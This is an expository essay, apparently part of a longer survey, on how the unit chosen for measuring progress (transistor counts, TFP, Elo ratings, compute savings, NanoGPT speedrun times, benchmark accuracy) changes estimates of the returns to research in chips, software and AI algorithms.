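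Over the longer period that Bloom and colleagues studied, the ratio gives an r of about 0.35, which implies a β of about 2.9 if λ is one. Their own method compares the fall in research productivity with the rise in A. It gives a higher β, 3.4, because it also counts the slowdown in TFP growth as a sign that research became harder.

### What constant output growth hides

The two methods must agree for chips because Bloom and colleagues held output growth constant at 35 percent a year. The trend in research productivity is therefore the inverse of the trend in research effort.

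The choice of which research to count therefore determines r. With the same output series, r is about 7.3 using the research series in which effort rises 8-fold, or 4.8 percent a year, and about 2.6 using the series for Intel and AMD alone, in which effort rises 352-fold, or 13.6 percent a year.

Constant growth also makes it impossible to estimate λ and β separately. If A grows by 35 percent a year and S by 7 percent, every pair of values for which λ × 7 equals β × 35 fits the data perfectly, including λ = 1 with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1. Both could also be zero, in which case chips would have improved by 35 percent a year however many people worked on them, and r would be zero divided by zero, which has no value. The ratio of growth rates thus measures the returns to research only if research effort affects progress, which cannot be established from two smooth exponential series.

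To separate the parameters, we need periods when effort grew unusually fast or slowly, so we can check whether progress also sped up or slowed down. Replacing the yearly figures for chips with a constant 35 percent removes the variation needed for this check.

According to Erdil and colleagues, estimating the idea production function requires data on at least three growth periods, meaning four successive values of A and the research effort in each period. The function has three unknowns, θ, β and λ, and each pair of successive values of A gives one equation. Allowing for even a simple kind of random noise requires one more period.

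Many more observations may not help if the two series move together. The survey's rule of thumb for estimating λ and β separately is to multiply the number of observations by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of A and S. In the American data ρ is about 0.974, so 67 years of figures hold about as much information on this point as three unrelated observations.

Erdil and colleagues estimated β at 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5, and λ at 1.3 with a standard error of 0.8. They could not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that research effort has no effect on TFP. Their estimate of r looks much more precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only after they discarded the simulated samples in which more research slows progress. Without that step, the standard error is 17.

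They regard beating λ = 0 as a basic test for any measure of research effort, and report that often no available measure passes it. They conclude that the TFP record is only weak evidence that the number of researchers matters, and that anyone who believes it does must have other reasons.

That is a fair reading, but the data have so little independent variation that the test could hardly have come out otherwise. For the same reason, they cannot rule out λ = 1 either. An estimate of r from these series also assumes that research drove TFP, which the data do not establish.

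### Raising the output measure to a power

Even if we knew λ and β exactly, r would still depend on how we chose to express progress. Chip engineers can describe the same advance by the number of transistors on a chip or by the width of each feature. If they halve the width of every feature, twice as many fit along each side of the chip and four times as many fit on its surface. For a chip of fixed size and layout, the number of transistors is therefore proportional to the square of the number of features per millimetre.

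In general, let B = A^k, where k is any positive number. B grows k times as fast as A, and A^(−β) is the same as B^(−β/k). The idea production function becomes

(growth rate of B) = kθ · B^(−β/k) · S^λ

The equation has the same form and the same λ as before, but β becomes β/k and r becomes kr. The table applies this to Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips, with λ set to one and effort growing 7 percent a year.

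| Output measure | Power of the transistor count | Doubling time | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1 | 2 years | 0.2 | 5 |
| Features per millimetre | 1/2 | 4 years | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Fifth root of transistors per chip | 1/5 | 10 years | 1 | 1 |

Each row describes the same chips and researchers. Saying that a doubling of research effort brings five doublings of transistors is equivalent to saying that it brings two and a half doublings of fineness.

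This change multiplies every growth rate by k. In the proportional unit, that alters the level of research productivity but not its trend, so productivity falls 18-fold in every row. In the level unit, even the direction of the trend depends on k. Each researcher adds more and more transistors per year, and more and more features per millimetre, but a constant amount to the fifth root of the transistor count. Each would add less and less to a still smaller power of the count.

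The same is true of any technology that follows the idea production function with β above zero. If we set k equal to β, each unit of S^λ adds a constant amount to the output measure, so by that standard ideas never get harder to find. This is another reason to describe trends in proportional units, because squaring the data doesn't change whether ideas appear to be getting harder to find. But r still changes with k, even when growth is measured proportionally throughout.

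A second equation that includes the output measure can fix k. TFP, for instance, multiplies the output an economy gets from given capital and labour. An appendix to the survey presents a model in which capital supplies the research effort. In that model, growth accelerates without limit if r + α is above one, where α is the exponent on capital in the output equation. If α is 0.3, this requires r to exceed 0.7.

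If we measured progress by the square of TFP, r would double. But output would then depend on the square root of the new measure, so the threshold would also double, to 1.4, and the forecast would stay the same. An error arises only if we measure r in one unit and the threshold in another. In AI, the corresponding equation links A to the research effort that AI systems supply.

### Using a logarithm by mistake

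Changing the power of A multiplies r by a known constant, which is easy to undo. Replacing A with its logarithm is a more serious problem, because the estimate then depends on where the series starts.

Suppose A and research effort both double every year for ten years. Each has doubled ten times, so r is 1. If an analyst instead measures output by the base-2 logarithm of A, output rises by one each year. If the logarithm rises from 10 to 20, it has doubled once while effort has doubled ten times, so the estimate of r is 0.1. If it rises from 100 to 110, it has grown by 10 percent, or about 0.14 of a doubling, so the estimate is 0.014.

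The technology is the same in both cases, and only the scale on which the analyst recorded A differs. Changing that scale, for example by comparing each program with one from 1990 instead of one from 2010, multiplies every value of A by the same number. The growth rate of A doesn't change, and neither does an estimate of r based on it. But the logarithm of A shifts by a fixed amount, which changes its percentage growth and therefore any estimate of r based on that growth. If the analyst set A to one in the first year, the logarithm would start at zero and the estimate of r would be infinite.

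A better statistical method cannot repair the estimate, because no constant β fits the logarithm, just as none fits a search of an exponential tail. The apparent β keeps rising with A, so research would seem to get harder ever more steeply even if each doubling of effort still doubled A.

The opposite mistake is to use the exponential of a measure that already grows exponentially. If X and research effort both double once, r is 1. But if X goes from 10 to 20, its exponential rises about 22,000-fold, or more than 14 doublings. If X goes from 100 to 200, the exponential doubles 144 times.

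### A rule that leaves the power open

Erdil and colleagues would choose among X, log X and exp X by asking which should eventually grow exponentially when research inputs do. In the ten-year example, A passes this test, while log A grows only linearly and exp A grows faster than exponentially.

The rule is sensible, but it doesn't single out one power of A. If A doubles every year, its square quadruples and its square root rises by 41 percent. All three grow exponentially and so satisfy the rule, yet they give values of r of 1, 2 and one half. The rule therefore guards against the unstable estimates of the last section, but it determines r only up to a factor of k, the power of A used.

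The test also concerns what should happen eventually, which a short record may not reveal. If American TFP rises linearly while research effort grows exponentially, as Philippon's results suggest, then TFP fails the test and the exponential of TFP passes.

The scale of the index then sets k implicitly. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, an increment of 0.0245 a year makes the exponential grow by about 2.5 percent a year. Dividing this rate by the 5.15 percent growth of research effort gives an r of about 0.5. With TFP set to 100 in 1947, as in many published indexes, the same calculation gives an r of about 48. Neither figure is meaningful without a reason why one point on the index should count as a particular percentage improvement.

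### Elo ratings and compute savings in chess

Computer chess has such an explanation. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which depend on their results against one another. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. With a gap of 100 rating points, for example, the stronger side is expected to score about 64 percent of the available game points, whether the ratings are 1,500 and 1,600 or 3,500 and 3,600.

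The rating therefore cannot be used as A. Suppose that a program gains 70 points a year for ten years while research effort grows by 23 percent a year. If the first version is rated 3,000, the rating grows by about 2 percent a year and the estimate of r is about 0.09. If the scale had put the same version at 1,000, the estimate would be about 0.23.

For the open-source program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues converted ratings into compute savings, the factor by which a newer version cuts the computation needed to play at a given strength. Stockfish's developers had published figures for how many points the program gains when it runs faster. From these, the survey took the compute saving from a gain of ΔE points as

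A = exp(ΔE / 142.987)

By this formula, a gain of about 99 points is equivalent to doubling computing power, so a version that is 99 points stronger can match the old one with half the computation. The constant plays the same role here as the base year did for TFP. Any other constant would also turn a steady gain in points into exponential growth, and so satisfy the rule, but it would give a different k.

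They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where the project tries out proposed changes. They had 255 observations of A, beginning in 2013. Progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network, so they fitted a version of the idea production function that allows for sudden jumps as well as ordinary noise.

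Their estimate of β is 0.48, with a standard error of 0.07, and their estimate of λ is 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. At a given level of efficiency, doubling the number of tests speeds progress by about 31 percent. At a given rate of testing, each doubling of efficiency slows further percentage gains by about 28 percent. The resulting r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the range within two standard errors of the estimate is about 0.5 to 1.1.

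The ratio of growth rates gives a very different r of 2.4, since efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. With the fitted values, 23 percent growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year, so for most of this period Stockfish improved much faster than it could in the long run. With λ at 0.39, S^λ takes nearly eight years to double, so a record of about ten years is too short for the effect of the starting point to fade. The fitted estimate is therefore more reliable.

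The Stockfish data also pass the test that the American TFP data failed. Erdil and colleagues rejected λ = 0, which would mean testing has no effect, with a p-value of about 0.004. They then fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the observations and used it to predict the rest. The version in which testing matters gave the actual outcomes a probability about 16 times as high as the version with λ = 0. This is modest evidence that testing contributes to progress. People may run more tests when the program seems easy to improve, so progress may partly explain the testing, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

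We can use the same ratings to see how a different k would change r. In the Elo system, the expected ratio of points won to points lost rises tenfold with each 400 rating points. If we measured output by that ratio, a 99-point rating gain would count as a 77 percent improvement instead of a doubling. That would make k about 0.82 and lower r from 0.825 to about 0.68, with a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

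The first range includes 1 and the second does not, although both come from the same games. A statement that r is "significantly below one" therefore means little without the unit. Compute savings are the better unit for estimating how much computation research can replace, and the winning ratio is better for someone who cares about winning matches.

The conversion also has a weakness, because it uses the same constant, k, for every version of Stockfish. If a doubling of computing power adds fewer points to a strong program than to a weak one, later rating gains represent larger compute savings than the formula gives. Because k would effectively change from version to version, no single correction to r could fix the error. The survey raises a similar problem for software generally. An improvement may save a larger share of the computation on big problems than on small ones, so a program may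 not have a single level of efficiency.

### Estimates for other software

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress each, but the equation needs four values of A. They therefore supplemented the data with prior assumptions about the parameters. These priors gave r a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from about 0.03 to 37.5. The table shows the estimates after they added the data, next to the simple ratio of growth rates.

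| Field and period | Doubling time of efficiency | Median r | 90 percent range | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.51 |

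Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. SAT solvers check whether logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources when costs and constraints are simple sums.

The ranges are much narrower than the prior range, but much of the narrowing comes from how the survey set up its assumptions. It centred the expected speed of progress on the ratio of growth rates, which helps explain why most of the medians lie close to that ratio. A single average rate also can't show whether a field was in steady growth. In chess, where the data allowed a check, the ratio was almost three times too high. Correcting an error of that size would lower the figure for computer vision from 1.45 to about 0.5.

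Research effort here is the number of distinct authors publishing on each subject, and it affects the results at least as much as the speed of progress does. SAT solvers have the highest r, although they improved far more slowly than computer vision. Multiplying the doubling time of efficiency by r gives the doubling time of effort, which is about eight years for SAT solvers and 13 months for computer vision.

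The count for computer vision covers only papers that also concern deep learning, which was a new and fast-growing field in 2012. A broader count of vision researchers would probably have grown more slowly. If it had doubled every three years, the ratio would be 4, close to the ratio for SAT solvers. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the data are too sparse to show which count is right.

The output figures also differ in quality. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers is inferred rather than measured directly. It combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a study's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. That finding is a lower bound, so algorithms may have improved faster, and r would then be higher.

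The rows don't share an output unit either. The figure for computer vision refers to computation, while the one for reinforcement learning refers to sample efficiency, meaning how few attempts a program needs to learn a task. The two are equivalent if every attempt takes the same amount of computation. But if a new algorithm halves the number of attempts and doubles the computation for each one, sample efficiency doubles while total computation stays the same.

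## Compute savings as the unit of progress in AI algorithms

Most estimates of the returns to AI research measure A by compute savings, as Erdil and colleagues did for Stockfish. This measure is attractive because researchers can count the arithmetic operations in a training run, and an operation is the same in image recognition as in language. Test scores are harder to compare. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, pointed out that a rise in accuracy from 94.99 to 99.99 percent is much more impressive than one from 89 to 94 percent, although both are five points.

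### Compute to a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers designed after AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's score. That score was 79.1 percent, the share of test images for which the right label was among AlexNet's five best guesses. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the number required had halved about every 16 months.

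The 44-fold saving is the product of two smaller savings. The 2019 design needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. GoogLeNet, an earlier successor to AlexNet, needed 11 times fewer passes, but each pass took more than twice as many operations, so the net saving was only about fourfold.

Small choices in training affect the measured saving. AlexNet had reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold saving. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how strongly each training step changes the network, which often raised the measured efficiency of later designs two- to fourfold without meaningfully affecting their final accuracy.

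The choice of target score matters even more. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains that an old program can reach an easy score with a little extra computation, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. If the score is hard, the old program might need an enormous amount of computation to reach it, and algorithms then seem to explain almost all of the progress.

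### Fitting a curve to many models

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu avoided the choice of a single score in a 2022 study of image classifiers by fitting one equation to many models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied the approach to more than 200 language models. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next piece of text) from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

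loss = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. To model algorithmic progress, *Algorithmic progress in language models* replaces N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year. A model from a later year then performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. The number of operations in training is proportional to N times D, so multiplying the two gains gives the total compute saving.

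This method uses every model in the data, whatever its score. But the equation assumes that effective size and effective data each grow by a constant factor every year, and that these factors are the same for small and large models. Because the method assumes a steady percentage gain, a good fit doesn't show that each new algorithm saves a fixed share of compute.

Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* reports a fitted rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for image classifiers. That is a 2.5-fold yearly saving in compute, with an 80 percent range from 1.8-fold to 6-fold. For language models, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold yearly saving.

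### Estimates since 2025

None of these figures extends past 2023. Two studies from December 2025 cover newer models and reach very different conclusions about how much the pace has changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 tests into a single capability scale for 179 models. It uses this scale to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving, and finds a rate higher than in earlier work but broadly consistent with it.

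*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

| What the estimate measures | Period | Yearly compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| Training an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
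| Image classification, fitted curve | 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold |
| Initial training of language models, fitted curve | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Matching an existing capability, later training stages included | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Much of the gap between the last two rows arises because the fitted curve covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while MIRI also included post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. A little extra training at that stage can greatly improve test scores without much effect on how well the model predicts text.

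The samples also differ: MIRI drew its line through the models that used the least training compute for their capability, while the fitted curve covers a much wider set of models. Developers who want to match an existing capability with less compute can also train a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model's training compute then excludes the compute used to train the larger one.

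In the comments on the post's forum version, the author answered doubts about particular models by pointing to three capability bands without those models, where the saving was still 16- to 26-fold a year. A commenter found these numbers reasonable for the cost of achieving a test score, but considered them an overestimate of algorithmic progress. That seems right, because newer models may have seen more of the test material in training, and models that reason at length use extra computation for each answer, which is not included in training compute.

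Most other estimates lie between the two. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three with halving times of six to eight months, including a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. One of the three is based on the falling prices of models rather than on training compute, so they agree less than they appear to. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly saving at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that better training data may account for most of the progress, which would make the label "algorithmic" inaccurate.

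This uncertainty directly affects the estimate of r. If research effort doubled every year, the ratio of growth rates would give an r of about 1.5 with a 2.8-fold yearly saving, 4 with a 16-fold saving and 5.9 with a 60-fold saving.

### When the order of improvements matters

Counting equal percentage savings as equal ideas works best if a given improvement always saves the same share of computation, regardless of which improvements came before it or how large the training run is.

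A training run might use 100 units of compute, 60 for one component and 40 for another. One idea halves the compute used by the larger component, and another halves the compute used by the smaller. Together they reduce the total to 50 units, but the percentage each idea saves depends on which comes first.

| Order | First saving | Second saving |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller component first | 20 units, or 20% | 30 units, or 37.5% |
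| Larger component first | 30 units, or 30% | 20 units, or 28.6% |

In absolute terms, each idea is worth the same whichever comes first. In the proportional unit, the idea for the smaller component gets about a third of the credit if it comes first and nearly half if it comes second, where credit is measured in logarithms so that the shares add up.

The opposite happens if an idea acts on the whole run. A method that halves the number of training steps saves 50 percent whenever it arrives, but that is 50 units of compute in a run that uses 100 and 25 units in one that uses 50. Percentages are therefore the stable unit for improvements that scale the total compute, and absolute amounts are the stable unit for improvements that each cut a separate part of it. Real training runs contain both kinds, because total compute is the number of steps times the compute per step, and the compute per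 step is a sum over the parts of the model.

The run ends up twice as efficient in either order, so A as a whole is the same, and an estimate of r that compares the start and end of a series doesn't depend on how the credit is divided. The order matters for measuring how much a particular idea, team or AI system contributed, or for combining the savings reported in separate papers into a total.

### Whether measured savings multiply

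Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether savings can be built up in this way. They ran an ablation on a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replacing its components with older versions one at a time. Most of the newer versions had each saved less than half of the computation.

They then reversed four of the changes at once: the activation function, the method of encoding word positions, the normalization of signals inside the network, and the learning-rate schedule. If the savings multiplied, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the old one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. A comparison going back to the LSTM, the main type of language network before the Transformer, found a 7.9-fold efficiency gain, against a predicted 21.7-fold gain.

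This can happen in the run with two components, where the improved version uses 50 units of compute. Undoing only the idea for the larger component raises compute use to 80, a factor of 1.6, and undoing only the other idea raises it to 70, a factor of 1.4. Multiplying these factors gives 2.24, but the true gain is 2. Ablations that start from the newest version therefore exaggerate the total gain when savings add rather than multiply.

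Gundlach and colleagues suggest another mechanism, that components are adapted to one another. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping in old parts one by one makes each modern part look more valuable than it was.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across several model sizes, while the separate savings come from individual training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues also used individual runs to measure the combined change, the gain was 2.7-fold. Adding the four separate savings in absolute terms, instead of multiplying them, also predicts about 2.7. One match in a network with 3.6 million parameters is weak evidence that savings add in general, and the fitted curves give a smaller gain than either adding or multiplying predicts. But both measurements suggest that multiplying the savings claimed in separate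 papers overstates progress.

### When savings grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues also tested whether an improvement saves the same share in large runs as in small ones. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured how quickly the loss fell as compute rose. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, they fitted

remaining loss = constant · C^(−s)

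where C is training compute. If two designs have the same exponent s, one saves the same share at every scale. This was nearly true of the modern Transformer and an early one, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067, so extra compute helped it less.

To see what this does to the saving, set the two losses equal and solve for the compute that the LSTM would need. Relative to the Transformer's compute, C, the requirement grows as

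C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^(0.33)

Each tenfold rise in compute slightly more than doubles the saving from replacing an LSTM with a Transformer. That saving was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models. Extrapolating to a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023 gives a saving of about 352-fold, and a further 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and training text. The saving from better balance also grows with scale, because the older rule for dividing compute between the two gets further from the best split as models get bigger.

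Including a 2.6-fold saving from the other changes, the total compute saving for 2012–2023 is about 3,360-fold, less than the 22,000-fold that the fitted curve implies. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the total comes from the two changes whose savings grow with compute. At small scale, the total is perhaps 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

Compute savings can overstate the number of new ideas because they can grow when developers only train larger models. Suppose developers discover nothing after the modern Transformer but keep increasing training compute about fourfold a year, as they have for notable models. By Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, the saving relative to an LSTM would keep growing by about 63 percent a year. If a 10 percent improvement counts as one idea, that growth would count as about five new ideas a year. The saving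 relative to an ordinary Transformer would not grow.

A rate of algorithmic progress therefore needs a stated reference algorithm and scale. Gundlach and colleagues' total works out at 2.1-fold a year when measured along a path of rising compute budgets. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a 2026 post from the same research group, reports that their results imply about 1.6-fold a year at a fixed 10^18 operations. With the same research effort, an r based on the fixed scale would be nearly 40 percent lower.

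The extrapolation is the weak point, because the experiments used around 10^16 to 10^17 operations and the 2023 budget is about 10^22. If the true gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the curve held to its measured value at 10^16 operations. Better tuning might also have improved the large LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale up. There is good evidence that the saving depends on scale, since it rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range of the experiments, but its size at the frontier is much less certain.

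*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the usual model, in which capability depends on A times training compute, misspecified because algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large runs. In its deliberately extreme alternative, better algorithms raise capability proportionally, but only while there is enough training compute to use them. A sudden leap in algorithms would then have a limited effect until developers had built up more compute. If something between the two models is right, past growth in A came partly from larger compute budgets and not from research alone.

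### One list of records in different units

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, holds the scale of training roughly constant. Contestants train a small language model of about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The contest's code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), lists every record with its date and a description. The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records up to March 2026, when the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

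Three of the records show how the units differ. In June 2024, a better learning rate and a new way of encoding word positions cut the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes. In November 2024, a switch to a newly released software library cut it from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. Both records saved 30 percent, but the first saved 13.6 minutes and the second only 2.2. The 23rd record, in May 2025, also counts as one record, but it saved only 0.4 percent, or less than a second.

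The table splits the list into three periods and gives the pace of progress in each. The last period starts at 3.01 minutes because the organisers retimed the 21st record after changes to the rules and the software.

| Period | Training time (minutes) | New records a month | Doublings of speed a month | Minutes saved a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to November 2024 | 45 to 7.2 | 1.8 | 0.48 | 6.9 |
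| November 2024 to January 2025 | 7.2 to 2.93 | 4.0 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 3.01 to 1.43 | 4.0 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

From the first period to the second, the pace of progress more than doubled when measured in records, barely changed in percentage terms, and fell to a quarter of its earlier level in minutes. From the second to the third, the number of records a month stayed the same, while the percentage pace fell more than sixfold. Research productivity can't be calculated from these rates of output because nobody recorded how much work went into each period. METR notes that the list leaves out failed attempts.

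Absolute progress can be measured in minutes saved or in training runs per hour, which is the natural unit if A is speed. Runs per hour rose by about 1.3 a month in the first period, 4.8 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The absolute pace was therefore slightly higher in the third period than in the first when measured in runs per hour, but about 60 times lower when measured in minutes saved. The proportional unit avoids this ambiguity because halving the time and doubling the speed are the same improvement.

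Contestants often think of improvements in seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* credits 16 improvements from 2025 with saving between half a second and 4 seconds each. A 4-second saving is about 2 percent of a three-minute run, but about 5 percent of the 77.34-second record that Wang (2026) reported in June 2026. That record improved on the previous one by 2.4 seconds, or 3 percent.

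The unit can also change which ideas seem to matter. METR sorted the records by where their main idea came from and classed about 20 as inventions made within the contest. Only one of these, the Muon optimizer, was among the first 20 records. Muon is a new method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, and it cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. By count it is one of about 20 inventions, but it accounts for about half of their combined percentage gain and at least about four fifths of the minutes they saved. None of these figures reflects Muon's later use in much larger models, such as Kimi K2.

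Another weakness of counting records is that the improvements get smaller. The average record cut the time by 17 percent in the first period, 9 percent in the second, and 1.3 percent in the third. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce these improvements, using 19 tasks drawn from the list. In each task, the agent starts from the previous record's code. A score that weighted the tasks equally would count a small improvement as much as a large one.

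The steady flow of records also rules out the simplest search model, in which researchers draw whole techniques from a fixed pool. In that model, four records a month would require the total number of draws to rise about 55-fold every month. Contestants instead modify the current best program, like the engineer who always starts from the best engine so far. That explains why improvements keep coming, but the percentage gain per improvement has still fallen.

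Measuring the speedrun in percentages still makes good physical sense. When the record stood at about 3 minutes, *Modded-NanoGPT* reported that the program trained on 0.73 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 10 billion for the original. This nearly 14-fold reduction accounts for almost all of the 15-fold speedup. Training on half as many tokens halves the time for every part of the run, so the saving is proportional to the total.

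For a second contest, which uses a model of about 350 million parameters, the organisers scaled up their best program for the small model in January 2025. The program was then 15 times as fast as the baseline on the small model and about 12 times as fast as the baseline on the larger one. An earlier version, from October 2024, was between 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as the original on the small model. Scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the performance of the corresponding baseline with 2.5 times less compute. These comparisons are rough, but the savings seem to shrink with model size, whereas the saving from the Transformer grew. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, expects that some of its tricks will not work at larger scales.

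The yearly rate of improvement depends on the start date. A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* instead spreads the gain over the seven years since OpenAI released GPT-2, the model that the contest's baseline imitates, and gets about 1.6-fold a year. The slower rate is the better estimate of how fast researchers discover improvements, because most of the early records applied techniques that others had already published. By METR's classification, such direct imports account for 6.7-fold of the 31-fold total, and ideas invented in the contest account for 1.6-fold.

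## Capability scores as an alternative unit for AI progress

People who use AI care more about what a model can do than about how many operations it took to train. We could therefore measure the output of AI research by capability scores and count each rise of a fixed size as one idea. Whether this alters the trend in research productivity depends on how the score changes with training computation.

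### When a point equals a percentage

If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for a given performance, developers who keep their budget unchanged get a model as good as twice the budget used to buy. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, A · F, where A is the compute saving and F is the computation actually used in training. Suppose that a score is linear in the logarithm of effective compute:

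score = k · log(A · F) + constant

For two models trained with the same F, it follows that

(change in score) = k · (change in log A)

Each doubling of A then adds the same number of points, whether the older model was weak or strong. Counting points and counting proportional compute savings give the same trend in research productivity.

The two units give different measures of research output if a doubling of effective compute doesn't always add the same number of points. Suppose it adds 3 points to a weak model but only 1.5 to a strong one. With F fixed, gaining 15 points a year then takes five doublings of A a year at first and ten later. Annual research output would stay constant in points but double in proportional savings.

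Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Models in a family share the same algorithms and data, so their scores differ mainly because of compute. The average k was 0.168, so doubling compute adds about 0.12 to a model's capability score. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap equivalent to about nine doublings of effective compute.

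Four models per family are too few to show that the line is straight. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, and they lacked the data to test whether savings depend on scale. The newest family, Llama 3.1, had the lowest k, 0.12, compared with 0.20 for Llama 2. The line could be starting to bend, which would mean each point now represents a larger compute saving. The difference could also be noise, and Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 estimate least.

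The value of k also affects r, the returns to research, because an analyst has to convert points into compute savings before calculating r, as with Elo ratings in chess. If research effort doubled every year, the estimates of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues would give an r of about 1.9 with the Llama 2 slope and 4.8 with the Llama 3.1 slope.

### Prediction loss

Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve for the modern Transformer in which the remaining loss (the part of the prediction error that better models can still remove) is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093. A given percentage cut in the remaining loss is therefore always equivalent to the same percentage increase in effective compute. For a 1 percent cut, the increase is about 11 percent.

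Equal absolute cuts in loss require different increases in compute. Lowering the remaining loss from 1.0 to 0.9 takes about three times as much effective compute, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 takes about 11 times as much. If a constant number of researchers reduced the compute that algorithms need by the same percentage every year, loss would fall by a smaller amount each year, and research would seem to be getting harder.

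Even the percentage version changes r. The inverse of the remaining loss is proportional to A raised to the power 0.093, so using it as the output measure multiplies r by 0.093. An r of 1.5 measured in compute savings becomes about 0.14.

### Benchmark accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, usually scored by the percentage that a model gets right. The result can also be expressed as an error rate or as odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The table shows four gains of ten percentage points.

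| Accuracy rises from | Fall in the error rate | Rise in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 percent | 11 percent | 2.25-fold |
| 50 to 60 percent | 20 percent | 1.5-fold |
| 80 to 90 percent | 50 percent | 2.25-fold |
| 89 to 99 percent | 91 percent | 12-fold |

In the model that Ho and colleagues fitted to 38 benchmarks, the log-odds of a correct answer are proportional to the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If capability is also linear in the logarithm of effective compute, then equal steps in log-odds on a benchmark correspond to equal proportional savings in compute. Compared with raising a score from 50 to 60 percent, raising it from 80 to 90 percent then takes twice as many doublings of effective compute, and raising it from 89 to 99 percent takes about six times as many.

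Other work supports using the error rate. Besiroglu and colleagues cite studies in which a model's error on new data falls as a power of its size, and therefore of the compute used. In that case, equal percentage cuts in error correspond to equal compute savings. The two rules nearly agree for strong models, because when accuracy is close to 100 percent, halving the errors slightly more than doubles the odds of a correct answer. They differ widely for weak models. For example, the gains in the first and third rows are equal in log-odds, but the later gain is about six times as large when measured by the logarithm of the error rate.

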